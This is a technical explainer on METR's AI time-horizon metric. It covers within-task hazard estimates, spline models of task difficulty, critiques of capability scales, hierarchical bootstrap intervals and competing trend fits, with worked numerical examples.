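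The same holds for a fitted Weibull curve, whose k is only a lower limit on the shape within tasks. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, yet the Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53. Hamilton's k values for agents are therefore not evidence of a declining hazard. Several people with different skills contributed to the human curve, so its lower k may only reflect greater variation among baseliners and their tasks.

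### What a second run adds

Repeated runs contain information that the average success rate loses. In Zhao's model, a task with difficulty Z has success probability

p = e^(−Z(t/s)^k)

If the runs are independent, the chance that two of them both succeed is p², which doubles the exponent. Lengthening the task by a factor of 2^(1/k) has the same effect. This is true whatever the value of Z, so it is also true of the average:

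chance of two successes at length t = chance of one success at length 2^(1/k) × t

With a constant hazard, an agent should pass one-hour tasks twice in a row as often as it passes two-hour tasks once. If the hazard rises within tasks, the equivalent task is shorter than two hours, and if the hazard falls, it is longer. For a curve with a slope of 0.8, the predictions at the 50% horizon are:

| Hazard within a task | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed |
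|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.8) | 50% | 33% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 50% | 36% |
| Rising (k = 2) | 50% | 43% |

GPT-5's results near its horizon give a rough example. If it had a 50% chance of passing each run of the tasks it sometimes passed and sometimes failed, two runs of the same task near the horizon would both succeed about 42% of the time. For slopes between 0.7 and 1.1, that implies a k between about 1.4 and 2.3.

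Zhao applied the method to all the agents in METR's public data and never found clear evidence of a declining hazard. For agents with horizons of at least 100 minutes, the results often suggested a rising hazard. The 95% interval for k was entirely above 1 for all five such agents in the original suite and for nine of the ten in Time Horizon 1.1.

Runs that METR launched together could agree for other reasons, such as a shared technical fault, and this would make k look too large. When Zhao used only pairs of runs from different batches, the result held for all five agents in the original suite but for only three of the five that could be tested in the newer one. It also weakened on tasks with measured human times, where none of the ten newer agents had an interval entirely above 1. Zhao says that these results failed to detect a declining hazard, and does not treat that failure as evidence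 against one. The signs of a rising hazard do count against a declining one, but they depend on which runs and tasks the analysis includes.

### The first steps of a long task

Even a precise value of k would describe the risk during a task only if the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard for the agent as a one-hour task. METR never observes the same task at two lengths and records only whether the agent succeeded at the end. Zhao proved that when such data are compatible with the assumption that the two are equally hard, no statistical method can use them to detect that it is false.

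Zhao therefore tested the assumption on an artificial task in which each step could be checked. The task was a chain of small calculations, each using the previous answer, and the 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. Zhao ran Qwen3-8B, an open language model, eight times on each version of 100 such chains. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but in 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

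The gap appeared in all four of Zhao's experiments. At lengths of 48 and 96 steps, it was larger for gpt-oss-20b than for Qwen3-8B. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the gap for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b.

If agent tasks work the same way, long tasks are harder from the start, and the estimate of k is too high. A value above 1 might then mean only that difficulty for agents grows faster than human time. Chains of arithmetic are very different from METR's software tasks, so nobody yet knows whether the software tasks show the same effect. Zhao suggests testing this by building tasks of different lengths with the same opening steps and recording whether each run is still on track at a fixed point.

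## Whether difficulty rises evenly with task length

Zhao's arithmetic chains raise the possibility that difficulty for agents grows at a different rate from human time. METR's formula can't represent this because it uses the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Each doubling of length therefore adds the same amount of difficulty, whether a task goes from four seconds to eight or from four hours to eight.

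Comparisons between horizons depend on this assumption. If all agents share a slope of 0.9, an agent whose horizon is ten times another's has 10^0.9, or about eight, times the other's odds of success on every task. This is true whether the two horizons are 3 and 30 minutes or 30 minutes and five hours. If difficulty rises faster at some lengths than at others, a tenfold rise in horizon can be a small improvement in one part of METR's chart and a large one in another.

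Kwa and colleagues had some evidence for this assumption. When they averaged success rates over all agents and plotted them against the logarithm of human time, a straight line fit with an R² of about 0.8. But their tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours, and a straight line can fit well over such a wide range even if the relationship bends across a few doublings of task length.

### Letting the line bend

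Nguyen and Fithian looked for such a bend in October 2026, using the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1 and the results of 26 agents. Their Model 1 gives agent j this chance of passing a task of length t:

logit p_j(t) = α_j − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α_j is the agent's ability and β is a slope shared by all agents. The function f converts log human time into difficulty. It is a monotone spline, which can bend but never fall, so longer tasks can't be easier on average. If f is a straight line, Model 1 becomes the shared-slope logistic regression. The agent's 50% horizon, h_j, is the length at which the logit is zero:

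log₂ h_j = f⁻¹(α_j / β)

The single curve f is fitted to the results of all 26 agents. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) fitted a separate spline to each agent, with far less data for each curve, which may be why the splines didn't beat the shared slope. If tasks of some length are unusually hard for agents, every agent's results should show it, and pooling makes the pattern easier to tell from noise.

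In its January note, METR (2026) recommended a monotone spline to anyone with a large enough benchmark. METR didn't use one itself, partly because its suite had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. That is a strong objection to fitting a separate curve for each agent, but a weaker one to fitting a single curve shared by all agents.

Model 2 adds a separate difficulty, θ, for each task:

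θ_i = f(log₂ T_i) + ξ_family + ε_i

logit p_ij = α_j − β × θ_i

The terms work as follows:

- f(log₂ T_i) is the average difficulty of tasks with human time T_i.
- ξ_family is an amount that all tasks in a family share. If crossword tasks are harder for agents than their lengths suggest, this term raises the difficulty of all of them together. It takes over the job of METR's square-root weights.
- ε_i is the task's own departure from the average. Both departures have a mean of zero, and their typical size can change with task length.

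An agent's runs on the same task are correlated, as shown by how often they all pass or all fail. Another parameter, ρ, allows for this correlation and reduces the influence of tasks with many runs.

The fitting procedure for Model 2 alternates between using the current f to improve the estimates of difficulty and ability and using those estimates to refit f. To get an agent's success rate at a given length, Nguyen and Fithian average over the departures that a new task from a new family might have, so the horizons are marginal.

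### Predicting unseen task families

Nguyen and Fithian tested both new models using the same five-fold test on unseen task families in which the shared slope had done better than METR's formula. Both models had better point estimates than the shared-slope regression on all 12 measures.

The 12 measures overlap heavily, so this is much weaker evidence than 12 independent measures would give. A Murphy diagram gives a more complete comparison because it plots how well a model separates success from failure at every probability level, instead of only at 50% and 80%. A model that is better at every level is better on every proper scoring rule, meaning every score whose expected value is best when the forecast equals the true probability. The baseline was worse at nearly every level above about 40%.

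Much of the gain came from agents with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For most individual agents, the confidence interval on the improvement included zero, so the case for the new models depends on the pooled results. The strongest agents' curves hardly change, so the bend has little effect on their horizon estimates, which now get the most attention.

### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

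The fitted f rises in a nearly straight line over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in this stretch are about equally hard for agents, even though the longest take people 15 times as long as the shortest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of length adds 0.1 logits of difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes and 0.6 logits above that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is 3.3 doublings, which add 0.33 logits. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also 3.3 doublings, but these add 2 logits. Three agents with horizons at those lengths would have the following success rates:

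| Agent's 50% horizon | 3-minute tasks | 30-minute tasks | 5-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 50% | 42% | 9% |
| 30 minutes | 58% | 50% | 12% |
| 5 hours | 91% | 88% | 50% |

The first two agents are almost equally good at everything, although one has ten times the horizon of the other. The third agent is far better than both, but the two gaps would look the same size on METR's chart.

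A flat stretch also makes horizons inside it hard to estimate precisely. In this example, an error of 0.2 logits in an agent's ability changes a horizon in the flat stretch by a factor of four, but one above 30 minutes by only about 26%. This may partly explain why the estimated horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by more than half when METR changed its suite. For some agents in this range, Nguyen and Fithian get horizons outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

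It isn't clear why a 25-minute task should be hardly any harder than a 3-minute one. Part of the reason may be that people spend much of their time on short tasks reading instructions. If reading time varies between tasks, long instructions could turn a 3-minute job into a 10-minute one without making it much harder for an agent, which reads quickly. A fixed reading time would have the opposite effect, because it would bring the recorded times of short tasks proportionally closer together and make difficulty seem to rise more steeply.

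The flat stretch could also come from the boundary between the single-step SWAA tasks and the longer HCAST tasks, where success rates drop sharply. HCAST tasks require the agent to use tools and submit its work in the right form. If these general requirements account for most of the difficulty of a short HCAST task, difficulty would jump at around one minute and then rise slowly until the work itself became the harder part.

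If that explanation is right, the flat stretch is specific to METR's suite. METR acknowledged in January that it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks when it updated the suite. With different short tasks, the curve could bend somewhere else or not at all.

### Two plots for checking a suite

Nguyen and Fithian suggest publishing two diagnostic plots with any set of time horizons. The plots show whether human time predicts difficulty and whether it does so equally well at every task length.

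The first plot shows each task's estimated difficulty against its human time, with the curve f drawn through the points. A dashed reference line rises by 0.71 standard deviations of difficulty for each standard deviation of log human time. At that slope, human time would explain half of the variation in difficulty, since 0.71² is 0.5. Human time is a good predictor of difficulty where f is at least as steep as the line. For METR's suite, f is steep enough overall, but it is less steep than the line for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes.

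The second plot has release dates along the bottom and success rates, in logits, up the side. Each of its seven curves follows one task length, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, across successive agents. Wide gaps between curves mean that task length greatly affects success. In METR's data, the curves for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks run close together. They cross the 50% line at the agents with 4-minute and 15-minute horizons, and the second agent is only slightly better than the first at every other length too.

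The second plot would hide the problem if it were drawn from a model that fits a straight line, because such a model always spaces the curves evenly.

Both plots rely on the assumptions that the tasks represent real work, that a single ability per agent is enough, and that human time means the same thing across tasks. Nguyen and Fithian make these assumptions and note that many critiques of time horizons concern them. The plots would be more informative for suites in other fields, since some of those suites show little relation between human time and success.

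### Ability in place of time

Model 2 produces an ability and a horizon for each agent. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities, which then almost exactly matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). But Model 2's own horizons differ visibly from METR's, mainly between 2 and 30 minutes.

This is because ability is converted to a time through f⁻¹. If ability rose steadily from one agent to the next, true horizons would rise at a steady rate to about 2 minutes, jump to 30 minutes, and then rise at the earlier rate again. METR's fit is a straight line, so its estimates would rise steadily throughout. They still rank and space the agents well because each estimate uses results from the whole suite, over which a straight line is nearly right.

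METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of human time. Nguyen and Fithian say that if f is in fact curved, the estimates shouldn't be called time horizons, though they remain valuable as measurements of ability. They also stress that the close match between METR's horizons and the abilities was partly luck, because the two would have matched less closely if f had been further from a straight line.

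The distinction is minor for most purposes. A horizon estimated at 10 minutes might really be 4 or 20, but agents with horizons in that range are now mainly of historical interest. The distinction matters more to anyone who dates a change in the pace of progress to 2023 or 2024, when the leading agents' horizons were crossing the flat stretch.

### Lewis's case against any such scale

Plotting abilities instead of horizons would avoid the bend, but it assumes that ability has meaningful units. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no available measure of AI capability has such units. Saying that progress is speeding up or slowing down requires an interval scale, on which every unit is the same size, as with degrees Celsius. Saying that one system is twice as capable as another also requires a true zero.

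Test scores don't show how many times better one person is than another. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but that doesn't make them 50% better. Time horizons look more promising because minutes have a true zero and equal units. Lewis accepts that time horizons measure time but denies that they measure capability in equal steps.

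Part of the argument is a reduction to absurdity. Lewis uses estimates that give Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute gain between them would be a bigger advance than all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. With the 80% horizons, the gain is only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But any quantity that keeps doubling gains more in its latest doubling than in all its earlier growth.

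Lewis also offers an explanation for the exponential growth in time horizons. Research on test-taking often finds that the time people spend on a question grows exponentially with the gap between its difficulty and their ability. If so, steady gains in an agent's ability would produce exponential growth in its horizon simply because of how the time people need grows with difficulty. METR's data fit this explanation. The logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the plain percentage of tasks passed, and the horizon roughly doubles with each additional six percentage points.

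Item response theory usually handles this by taking the scale from the fitted model. Lewis replies that the size of each step then depends on the model's formula. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, uses a logistic curve, on which going from 70% to 90% on a benchmark is 1.6 times as big a step as going from 50% to 70%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, also reports a version in which scores rise in a straight line with capability between 0% and 100%, which makes the two steps equal. The two versions fit the data almost equally well, with an R² of 0.864 for the logistic and 0.868 for the straight line. Lewis concedes that the choice of formula would hardly alter the broad trend across many systems.

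The units of a Rasch model are easier to defend as real units, because one unit of ability always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, whatever the task. This applies to the abilities in Nguyen and Fithian's Model 2. But Lewis argues that those abilities would then measure only how well an agent does on questions of this kind. How that relates to skill at software engineering, or to capability in general, is still unknown.

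Lewis suggests that the apparent speed-up in 2024 on METR's chart might come from a change of tasks and not from faster progress. Raw scores on the suite start rising faster once agents pass about 25% of it, which is roughly where the SWAA tasks end and HCAST begins. An HCAST task may need many small steps to go right in a row, which magnifies small differences between agents. For example, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps 35% of the time, compared with 60% for an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time.

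The suggestion is plausible but untested. Models 1 and 2 can't test it because they assume that all tasks separate strong agents from weak ones equally sharply. Lewis uses the same idea to explain why Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls when its failures on short tasks become successes. The evidence is less favourable to that explanation, since METR found that leaving out the SWAA tasks changes horizons by less than 10%.

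### Horizons as a measure in their own right

A time horizon can be useful without measuring capability in equal steps, and this is the best reply to Lewis. For example, we can check whether an agent passes half of the tasks in the suite that take people two hours. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier forum post that makes many of the same complaints about benchmark scores, lists METR's horizons among the exceptions because their units are natural.

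METR's claims are also narrower than the ones Lewis attacks. METR wrote in its January note that the figures that matter most are the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the date at which the trend reaches one working month, which a straight-line extrapolation put in 2030. Both figures concern how long tasks take humans. Someone who wants to know when agents will pass half of all month-long software tasks doesn't need to know whether they will be twice as capable by then.

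The comparison between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 is also less striking on the logarithmic scale that METR uses for its trend. On that scale, the step is 1.3 doublings, a tenth of the roughly 13 doublings from GPT-2's two seconds to Opus 4.5. Nguyen and Fithian's result gives a reason to prefer this scale, since equal steps in METR's log horizons correspond closely to equal steps in Rasch ability, each of which multiplies the odds of success on the suite's tasks by the same factor.

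This reply defends METR's narrower claims, but not the popular reading of the chart as proof that AI capability in general is growing exponentially. Even AI's usefulness to software engineers seems to follow a different trend. Lewis notes that horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of engineers went from finding a 20% slowdown with AI to finding a speed-up of about 20%, with many caveats.

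The reply also works only if a horizon is a length of time, which the bend in f calls into question. Between 2 and 30 minutes, METR's figures track ability more closely than time, and Model 2's horizons better answer a question about human time.

### Tasks longer than the suite

The curve beyond 30 hours, where METR's suite had no tasks, matters most for forecasts. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume in advance that longer tasks will continue the line, and they sketch a curve with further flat and steep stretches after one day. If week-long tasks are barely harder for agents than day-long ones, horizons will rise quickly through that range with little improvement in ability, but if they are much harder, the trend will slow even while agents keep improving at the same rate.

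Forecasts can be very sensitive to whether difficulty rises evenly with task length. The AI Futures Project's model of AI progress has a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. According to *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, changing it from 0.92, where each doubling is slightly easier, to 1, where all are equal, moves the model's date for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. The shape of f is only one of several things that could make doublings easier, and METR's trend up to 30 hours can't determine the parameter's value.

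The longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update should make it possible to extend the curve, but their human times are estimates, and f relates difficulty to the recorded time. If researchers overestimate the length of week-long tasks more than that of day-long ones, the curve will look flatter than it is, and they won't be able to tell from the agents' results whether the flatness comes from the tasks or the estimates.

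## Confidence intervals from the hierarchical bootstrap

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each horizon estimate. The interval usually runs from about half to about twice the estimate and is wider for the strongest agents. METR gets the interval by refitting the success curve to thousands of randomly resampled versions of the agent's results, a method called the bootstrap.

### Resampling runs, tasks or families

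Ideally, an analyst would measure the uncertainty in a horizon by building many new task suites of the same kind, testing the agent on each, and seeing how much the horizon varies. That would cost too much, so the bootstrap uses the existing data as a stand-in for the wider population of tasks. A programming lesson from the UCSB Library describes the basic bootstrap. The analyst draws a sample of the same size as the original data, with replacement, so some observations appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst draws many such samples, computes the estimate on each, and uses the spread of the estimates to judge the uncertainty. The middle 95% of the estimates gives a 95% interval.

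The plain bootstrap assumes that observations are independent, but an agent's runs on the same task are usually correlated. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks six times each, always passing five of them and always failing the other five. Resampling the 60 runs individually treats them as 60 independent results, which gives the success rate a standard error of √(0.25/60), or 6.5 percentage points. But repeat runs of a task add no information here, because they always have the same outcome. The data contain only ten independent results, so the standard error should be √(0.25/10), or 15.8 points. A confidence interval based on resampling individual runs would be less than half as wide as it should be.

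Real agents are only slightly less extreme than this. For GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon, the correlation between two runs of the same task would be about 2/3 if the agent had a 50% chance of passing each task with mixed results. Six runs of a task would then contain as much information as 6/(1 + 5 × 2/3), or about 1.4, independent runs, and an interval computed by resampling runs individually would again be about half as wide as it should be.

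The same problem arises with task families. An agent tends to pass or fail tasks in the same family together, so a new suite without the crossword family would lose all of that family's successes at once. Resampling tasks one by one would almost never leave out a whole family.

The job-search company Indeed (2026) compared five bootstrap strategies on simulated outputs from a language model that answers each input several times. It judged them by how often their intervals contained the true value and how narrow the intervals were. It recommends resampling the inputs and keeping all the runs of each input together. In METR's data, the task family is the largest unit within which results are correlated.

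### The three-level algorithm

METR's bootstrap is hierarchical, which means that it resamples families, then tasks, then runs. For one agent, it works as follows:

1. Draw task families with replacement, as many as the suite contains.
2. From each drawn family, draw tasks with replacement, as many as the family contains.
3. For each drawn task, draw runs with replacement, as many as the agent made.
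4. Recompute the success rates and the family weights for the new collection.
5. Refit the success curve and record the horizon.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 many times. Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 resamples.
7. Sort the recorded horizons. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

Time Horizon 1.1 has 79 task families, and each is missing from about 37% of the resamples, since (1 − 1/79)^79 ≈ 0.37. The interval therefore reflects how much the estimated horizon depends on which families are in the suite.

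An early version of METR's code skipped the reweighting in step 4. Kwa and colleagues included this omission among the repository issues they used to compare maintainers with newcomers. A maintainer fixed it in 20 minutes, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 scored zero in all 15 of their runs. According to METR, the program recomputed the weights for every resample by March 2026.

Resampling families, tasks and runs slightly overstates the noise. Luck in individual runs already affects each family's results, so resampling whole families would be enough to include it, and redrawing tasks and runs counts it again. In a balanced suite with many tasks and runs, the bootstrap counts the variance from runs about three times and the variance from tasks about twice. The effect on METR's intervals is probably small, because an agent's runs all agree on most tasks, and redrawing those runs changes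 nothing. Zhao avoids the issue by resampling only families, 1,000 times per estimate.

### One resample by hand

Take an invented suite with three families and only two task lengths. The agent has attempted each task four times.

| Task | Family | Human time | Passes out of 4 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | 15 minutes | 3 | 0.71 |
| A2 | A | 4 hours | 1 | 0.71 |
| B1 | B | 15 minutes | 4 | 0.71 |
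| B2 | B | 4 hours | 0 | 0.71 |
| C1 | C | 4 hours | 2 | 1 |

The tasks have two lengths and the curve has two parameters, so the best-fitting curve passes exactly through the weighted success rate at each length, and we can calculate the horizon by hand. The rates are 87.5% at 15 minutes and 28% at four hours, with logits of 1.95 and −0.94. The logit falls by 2.89 over four doublings of task length and reaches zero after 2.69 doublings. The horizon is therefore 15 × 2^2.69, or 97 minutes.

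Now draw three families with replacement. Suppose the draw is A, C, A, which leaves out family B. From the first copy of A we draw tasks A1 and A2, from C its only task, and from the second copy of A we happen to draw A1 twice. Redrawing the four runs of each task gives:

| Drawn task | Human time | Passes in the redrawn runs | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 15 minutes | 2 out of 4 | 0.5 |
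| A2 | 4 hours | 1 out of 4 | 0.5 |
| C1 | 4 hours | 2 out of 4 | 1 |
| A1 | 15 minutes | 4 out of 4 | 0.5 |
| A1 | 15 minutes | 3 out of 4 | 0.5 |

Family A now supplies four tasks, so each has a weight of 1/√4. The success rates are 75% and 42%, the logit reaches zero after 3.06 doublings, and the horizon is 125 minutes. (If the two copies of A counted as separate families, the weights would stay at 0.71 and the horizon would be 111 minutes.)

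Other draws can give very different answers:

| Families drawn | Success on 15-minute tasks | Success on 4-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, A | 75% | 42% | 2 h 5 min |
| A, B, B | 85% | 8% | 48 min |
| A, C, C | 75% | 58% | 13 h 36 min |
| C, C, C | no tasks | 50% | cannot be fitted |

In the third row, the agent passes more than half of the longest tasks in the resample, so the horizon comes from extending the curve well past four hours. The last row has a 1 in 27 chance of being drawn. A suite of three families is far too small for this method, but the same problems occur less severely when only a few of a suite's tasks are long enough to challenge a strong agent.

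### Reading a real interval

In its January 2026 note, METR explains how to read its intervals, using Claude Opus 4.5 as an example. The agent's horizon on the original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa, who wrote the note, says that if METR happened to draw harder tasks, its code would give a horizon below 1 hour 49 minutes 2.5% of the time. He also says he has no idea whether the true figure is three and a half hours or six and a half.

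The lower end is 2.7 times shorter than the estimate, while the upper end is 4.2 times longer. To see why, suppose an agent passes 90% of 15-minute tasks in every resample, but its success on eight-hour tasks depends on which ones come up:

| Success on 8-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3 h |
| 40% | 4 h 40 min |
| 50% | 8 h |
| 60% | 17 h 30 min |
| 70% | 70 h |

Subtracting 20 percentage points from the middle row divides the horizon by 2.6, but adding 20 multiplies it by almost nine. Extra successes on long tasks both raise and flatten the curve, so it falls to 50% only at a much longer task length. If the agent also passed 90% of the eight-hour tasks, the curve would be level and there would be no horizon. The original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so a resample could easily leave out several that Opus 4.5 had failed.

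Because the interval's limits are percentiles, a few absurd results have little effect on it. A resample with a horizon of a thousand years counts the same as one just above the upper limit, since only its rank matters. But if more than 2.5% of the resampled curves never fall to 50%, the interval has no finite upper limit. Zhao, who bootstraps a different quantity from the same data, marks any interval for which more than 5% of the refits fail and leaves it out of the results.

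The upper end is also somewhat random. METR has published values of 1,225, 1,268 and 1,285 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the original suite, probably because each bootstrap draws different resamples. These differences are too small to matter in an interval this wide.

### Comparing two agents

The horizon estimates of two agents tested on the same suite share much of their random error. If the suite's two-hour tasks happen to be easy for agents, both estimates will be too long, but their ratio may still be about right.

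Kwa and colleagues measured part of this overlap. They calculated each agent's excess success rate on each task, which is the difference between its actual success rate and the rate predicted from the task's length, divided by the predicted rate. The average correlation between agents was 0.38 for these excess rates, compared with 0.71 for raw success rates. Task length therefore explains much, but far from all, of the agreement between agents.

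How much this helps a comparison depends on the correlation, ρ, between the errors in the two log horizons. If both horizons are equally uncertain, then

uncertainty of the log ratio = √(2(1 − ρ)) × uncertainty of one log horizon

The ratio of two agents' horizons is more uncertain than either horizon when ρ, the correlation between the two log-horizon estimates, is below 0.5, equally uncertain at 0.5, and less uncertain above it. Suppose one agent has a horizon of 60 minutes (confidence interval 30 to 120) and another has a horizon of 100 minutes (50 to 200). The second horizon is 1.7 times the first, but the intervals overlap heavily. If ρ is 0.9, the interval for the ratio is 1.2 to 2.3, so the second agent is clearly better on this kind of task. If ρ is 0.5, the interval is 0.8 to 3.3, so the first agent could be better.

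The 0.38 figure averages over all pairs of agents, including pairs whose horizons depend on quite different tasks, and luck in single runs lowers it, so it isn't an estimate of ρ. Agents of similar ability probably have more strongly correlated errors. Kwa writes in the January note that the error bars for comparisons are only a bit smaller than those for single horizons, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new agent is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

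METR's published intervals can't give the uncertainty of a comparison between two agents, because they don't include the correlation between the agents' estimates. The right method is a paired bootstrap, which draws one set of families and tasks, fits both agents to it, records the ratio of their horizons, and repeats. According to METR's March note, the bootstrap is done independently for each agent. If that means each agent gets its own resamples, the correlation is lost, and anyone comparing two agents would need to run a paired bootstrap on the public data.

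### The growth rate and its interval

Kwa and colleagues fitted the trend in a second stage, after estimating the horizons. They used ordinary least squares to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, with one point for each frontier agent:

log h = a + b × release date

The doubling time is (log 2)/b, and refitting the line to the horizons from each resample also gives an interval for it. In the 2025 paper, which had 12 frontier agents, the doubling time was 207 days, with an interval from 166 to 240 days. This is an uncertainty of roughly 19%, whereas single horizons were uncertain by a factor of about two.

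Kwa and colleagues explain the difference by the shared errors, which move the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

This argument is strongest for errors that affect all agents equally, but many errors don't. GPT-2's horizon of two seconds depends on the SWAA tasks, while o3's 110 minutes depends on much longer ones. If the long tasks happen to be easy, the horizons of recent agents are overestimated and those of early agents aren't, which makes the fitted trend too steep. Over the whole period this effect is small, because 110 minutes is 11.7 doublings above two seconds. Doubling the horizons of only the latest agents would raise the measured growth by at most about 9%. The same error would have a larger effect on a trend fitted to two years of data, which covers far fewer doublings.

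Resampling separately for each agent would treat such errors as independent between neighbouring agents. The errors would then partly cancel out in the regression, and the confidence interval for a recent trend could be too narrow.

Resampling tasks also keeps the set of agents fixed. Kwa and colleagues examined this in a separate sensitivity analysis, perturbing one part of the analysis at a time, 10,000 times each. They resampled tasks, runs and agents, varied the weighting and regularisation, and added random noise to the human times. After each perturbation, they extrapolated the trend to estimate when the horizon would reach one working month. The overall 80% interval for that date was about two years wide and centred on mid-2029. Using only the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 brought the date forward to around 2027, but they had little confidence in that estimate because it was based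 on seven agents. They also warned that the analysis left out most of their uncertainty, which came from possible changes in the trend and from the difference between METR's tasks and real work.

### Four trends that fit equally well

All of these intervals assume exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues chose it because a straight line fitted the logarithm of the horizon with an R² of at least 0.96, while linear and hyperbolic curves fitted the horizon itself poorly. With only 12 agents, they thought a curve with more parameters would be more likely to overfit than to predict well.

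Moss, whose Bayesian model also produced the estimate of the difficulty spread, tested other shapes. In that model, each agent has an ability that scatters around a trend over time. Moss tried four trends:

- A straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in horizons.
- A quadratic curve, which lets growth speed up.
- A power law, which could bend either way and in practice bent upwards.
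- A saturating curve, which levels off.

All four models fitted the results from Time Horizon 1.1 about equally well. Their Brier scores, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, were all about 0.067. Their leave-one-out scores, which measure how well a model predicts results left out of the fit, differed by at most about six points.

The four curves gave very different forecasts. The saturating curve almost never reached a one-month horizon, while the other three eventually pass any threshold. Moss concludes that a forecaster's prior beliefs about the trend's shape largely determine the forecast.

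Kwa replied that METR has data going back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted all four trends to the combined data from both suites. The leave-one-out scores differed by at most about three points, so including the older agents didn't make it easier to tell the trends apart.

The four versions nearly tie partly because of how they were tested. In Moss's model, each agent's ability can depart from the trend, so when one result is left out, the agent's other results still largely determine its ability, whatever the trend's shape. All four versions should therefore predict the missing result about equally well. Predicting all of the newest agents' results from the older agents' results would be a harder test, but it still couldn't show which trend will hold several years later.

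The interval of 166 to 240 days for the growth rate therefore assumes that growth is exponential. It doesn't account for the chance that growth will speed up or level off.

### What the interval covers

The bootstrap accounts for chance variation in which tasks of this general kind ended up in the suite and in how each run went. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in the estimated time horizons.

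In one of his checks, Barry dropped the public tasks, which make up about 15% of Time Horizon 1.1 and include all five of its RE-Bench tasks. Most agents' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench. On four of those tasks, Opus 4.5 had passed 0–50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 passed 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the successes are legitimate. A suite with a few more or fewer optimisation problems would have given this agent a very different horizon.

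The interval leaves out uncertainty about anything that stays the same in every resample, including the recorded human times and the logistic shape of the curve. The alternative curves Barry tried generally kept recent agents' horizons inside their intervals. Still, an error in the times or the curve can push many resamples in the same direction, which shifts the whole interval without widening it.

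The resamples also contain only tasks from METR's suite. According to the January note, agents' horizons on visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, which puts them far outside any published interval. No resample of Time Horizon 1.1 can include a task longer than 30 hours.

### The new suite as a check

METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1 offered a rare chance to compare the intervals with what happened when the tasks changed. These are the estimates for seven agents, in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets:

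| Agent | Change | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11% | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
| GPT-5 | +55% | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| o3 | +29% | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | +18% | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7% | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | −57% | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
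| GPT-4 (March 2023) | −35% | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |

Six of the seven new estimates lie inside the old intervals. The exception is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose new horizon is just below the old lower limit.

This is weaker support than it looks, because the suites share 155 tasks, and METR points out that its intervals describe what would happen with an entirely new set. As a rough estimate, if a log horizon behaved like an average over independent tasks, moving from a suite of 170 tasks to one of 228 that includes 155 of them would typically change it by only about 0.6 times the old standard error. By that estimate, the November GPT-4's horizon should rarely have fallen by more than a factor of 1.6, but it fell by a factor of 2.4. GPT-5's rise of 55% is about as large as chance alone should produce.

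Besides changing the mix of tasks, METR had replaced Vivaria, its own evaluation software, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

To test the effect of the new software, METR ran five agents on the original tasks in both systems. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. All of these changes are well within the published intervals, but those intervals are unsuitable for this comparison because the tasks were the same both times. METR therefore compared the scores task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts and tools suited them. On the new suite, the two systems gave very similar horizons for the three agents that METR tested on both, so METR attributes only a small share of the overall changes to the software.

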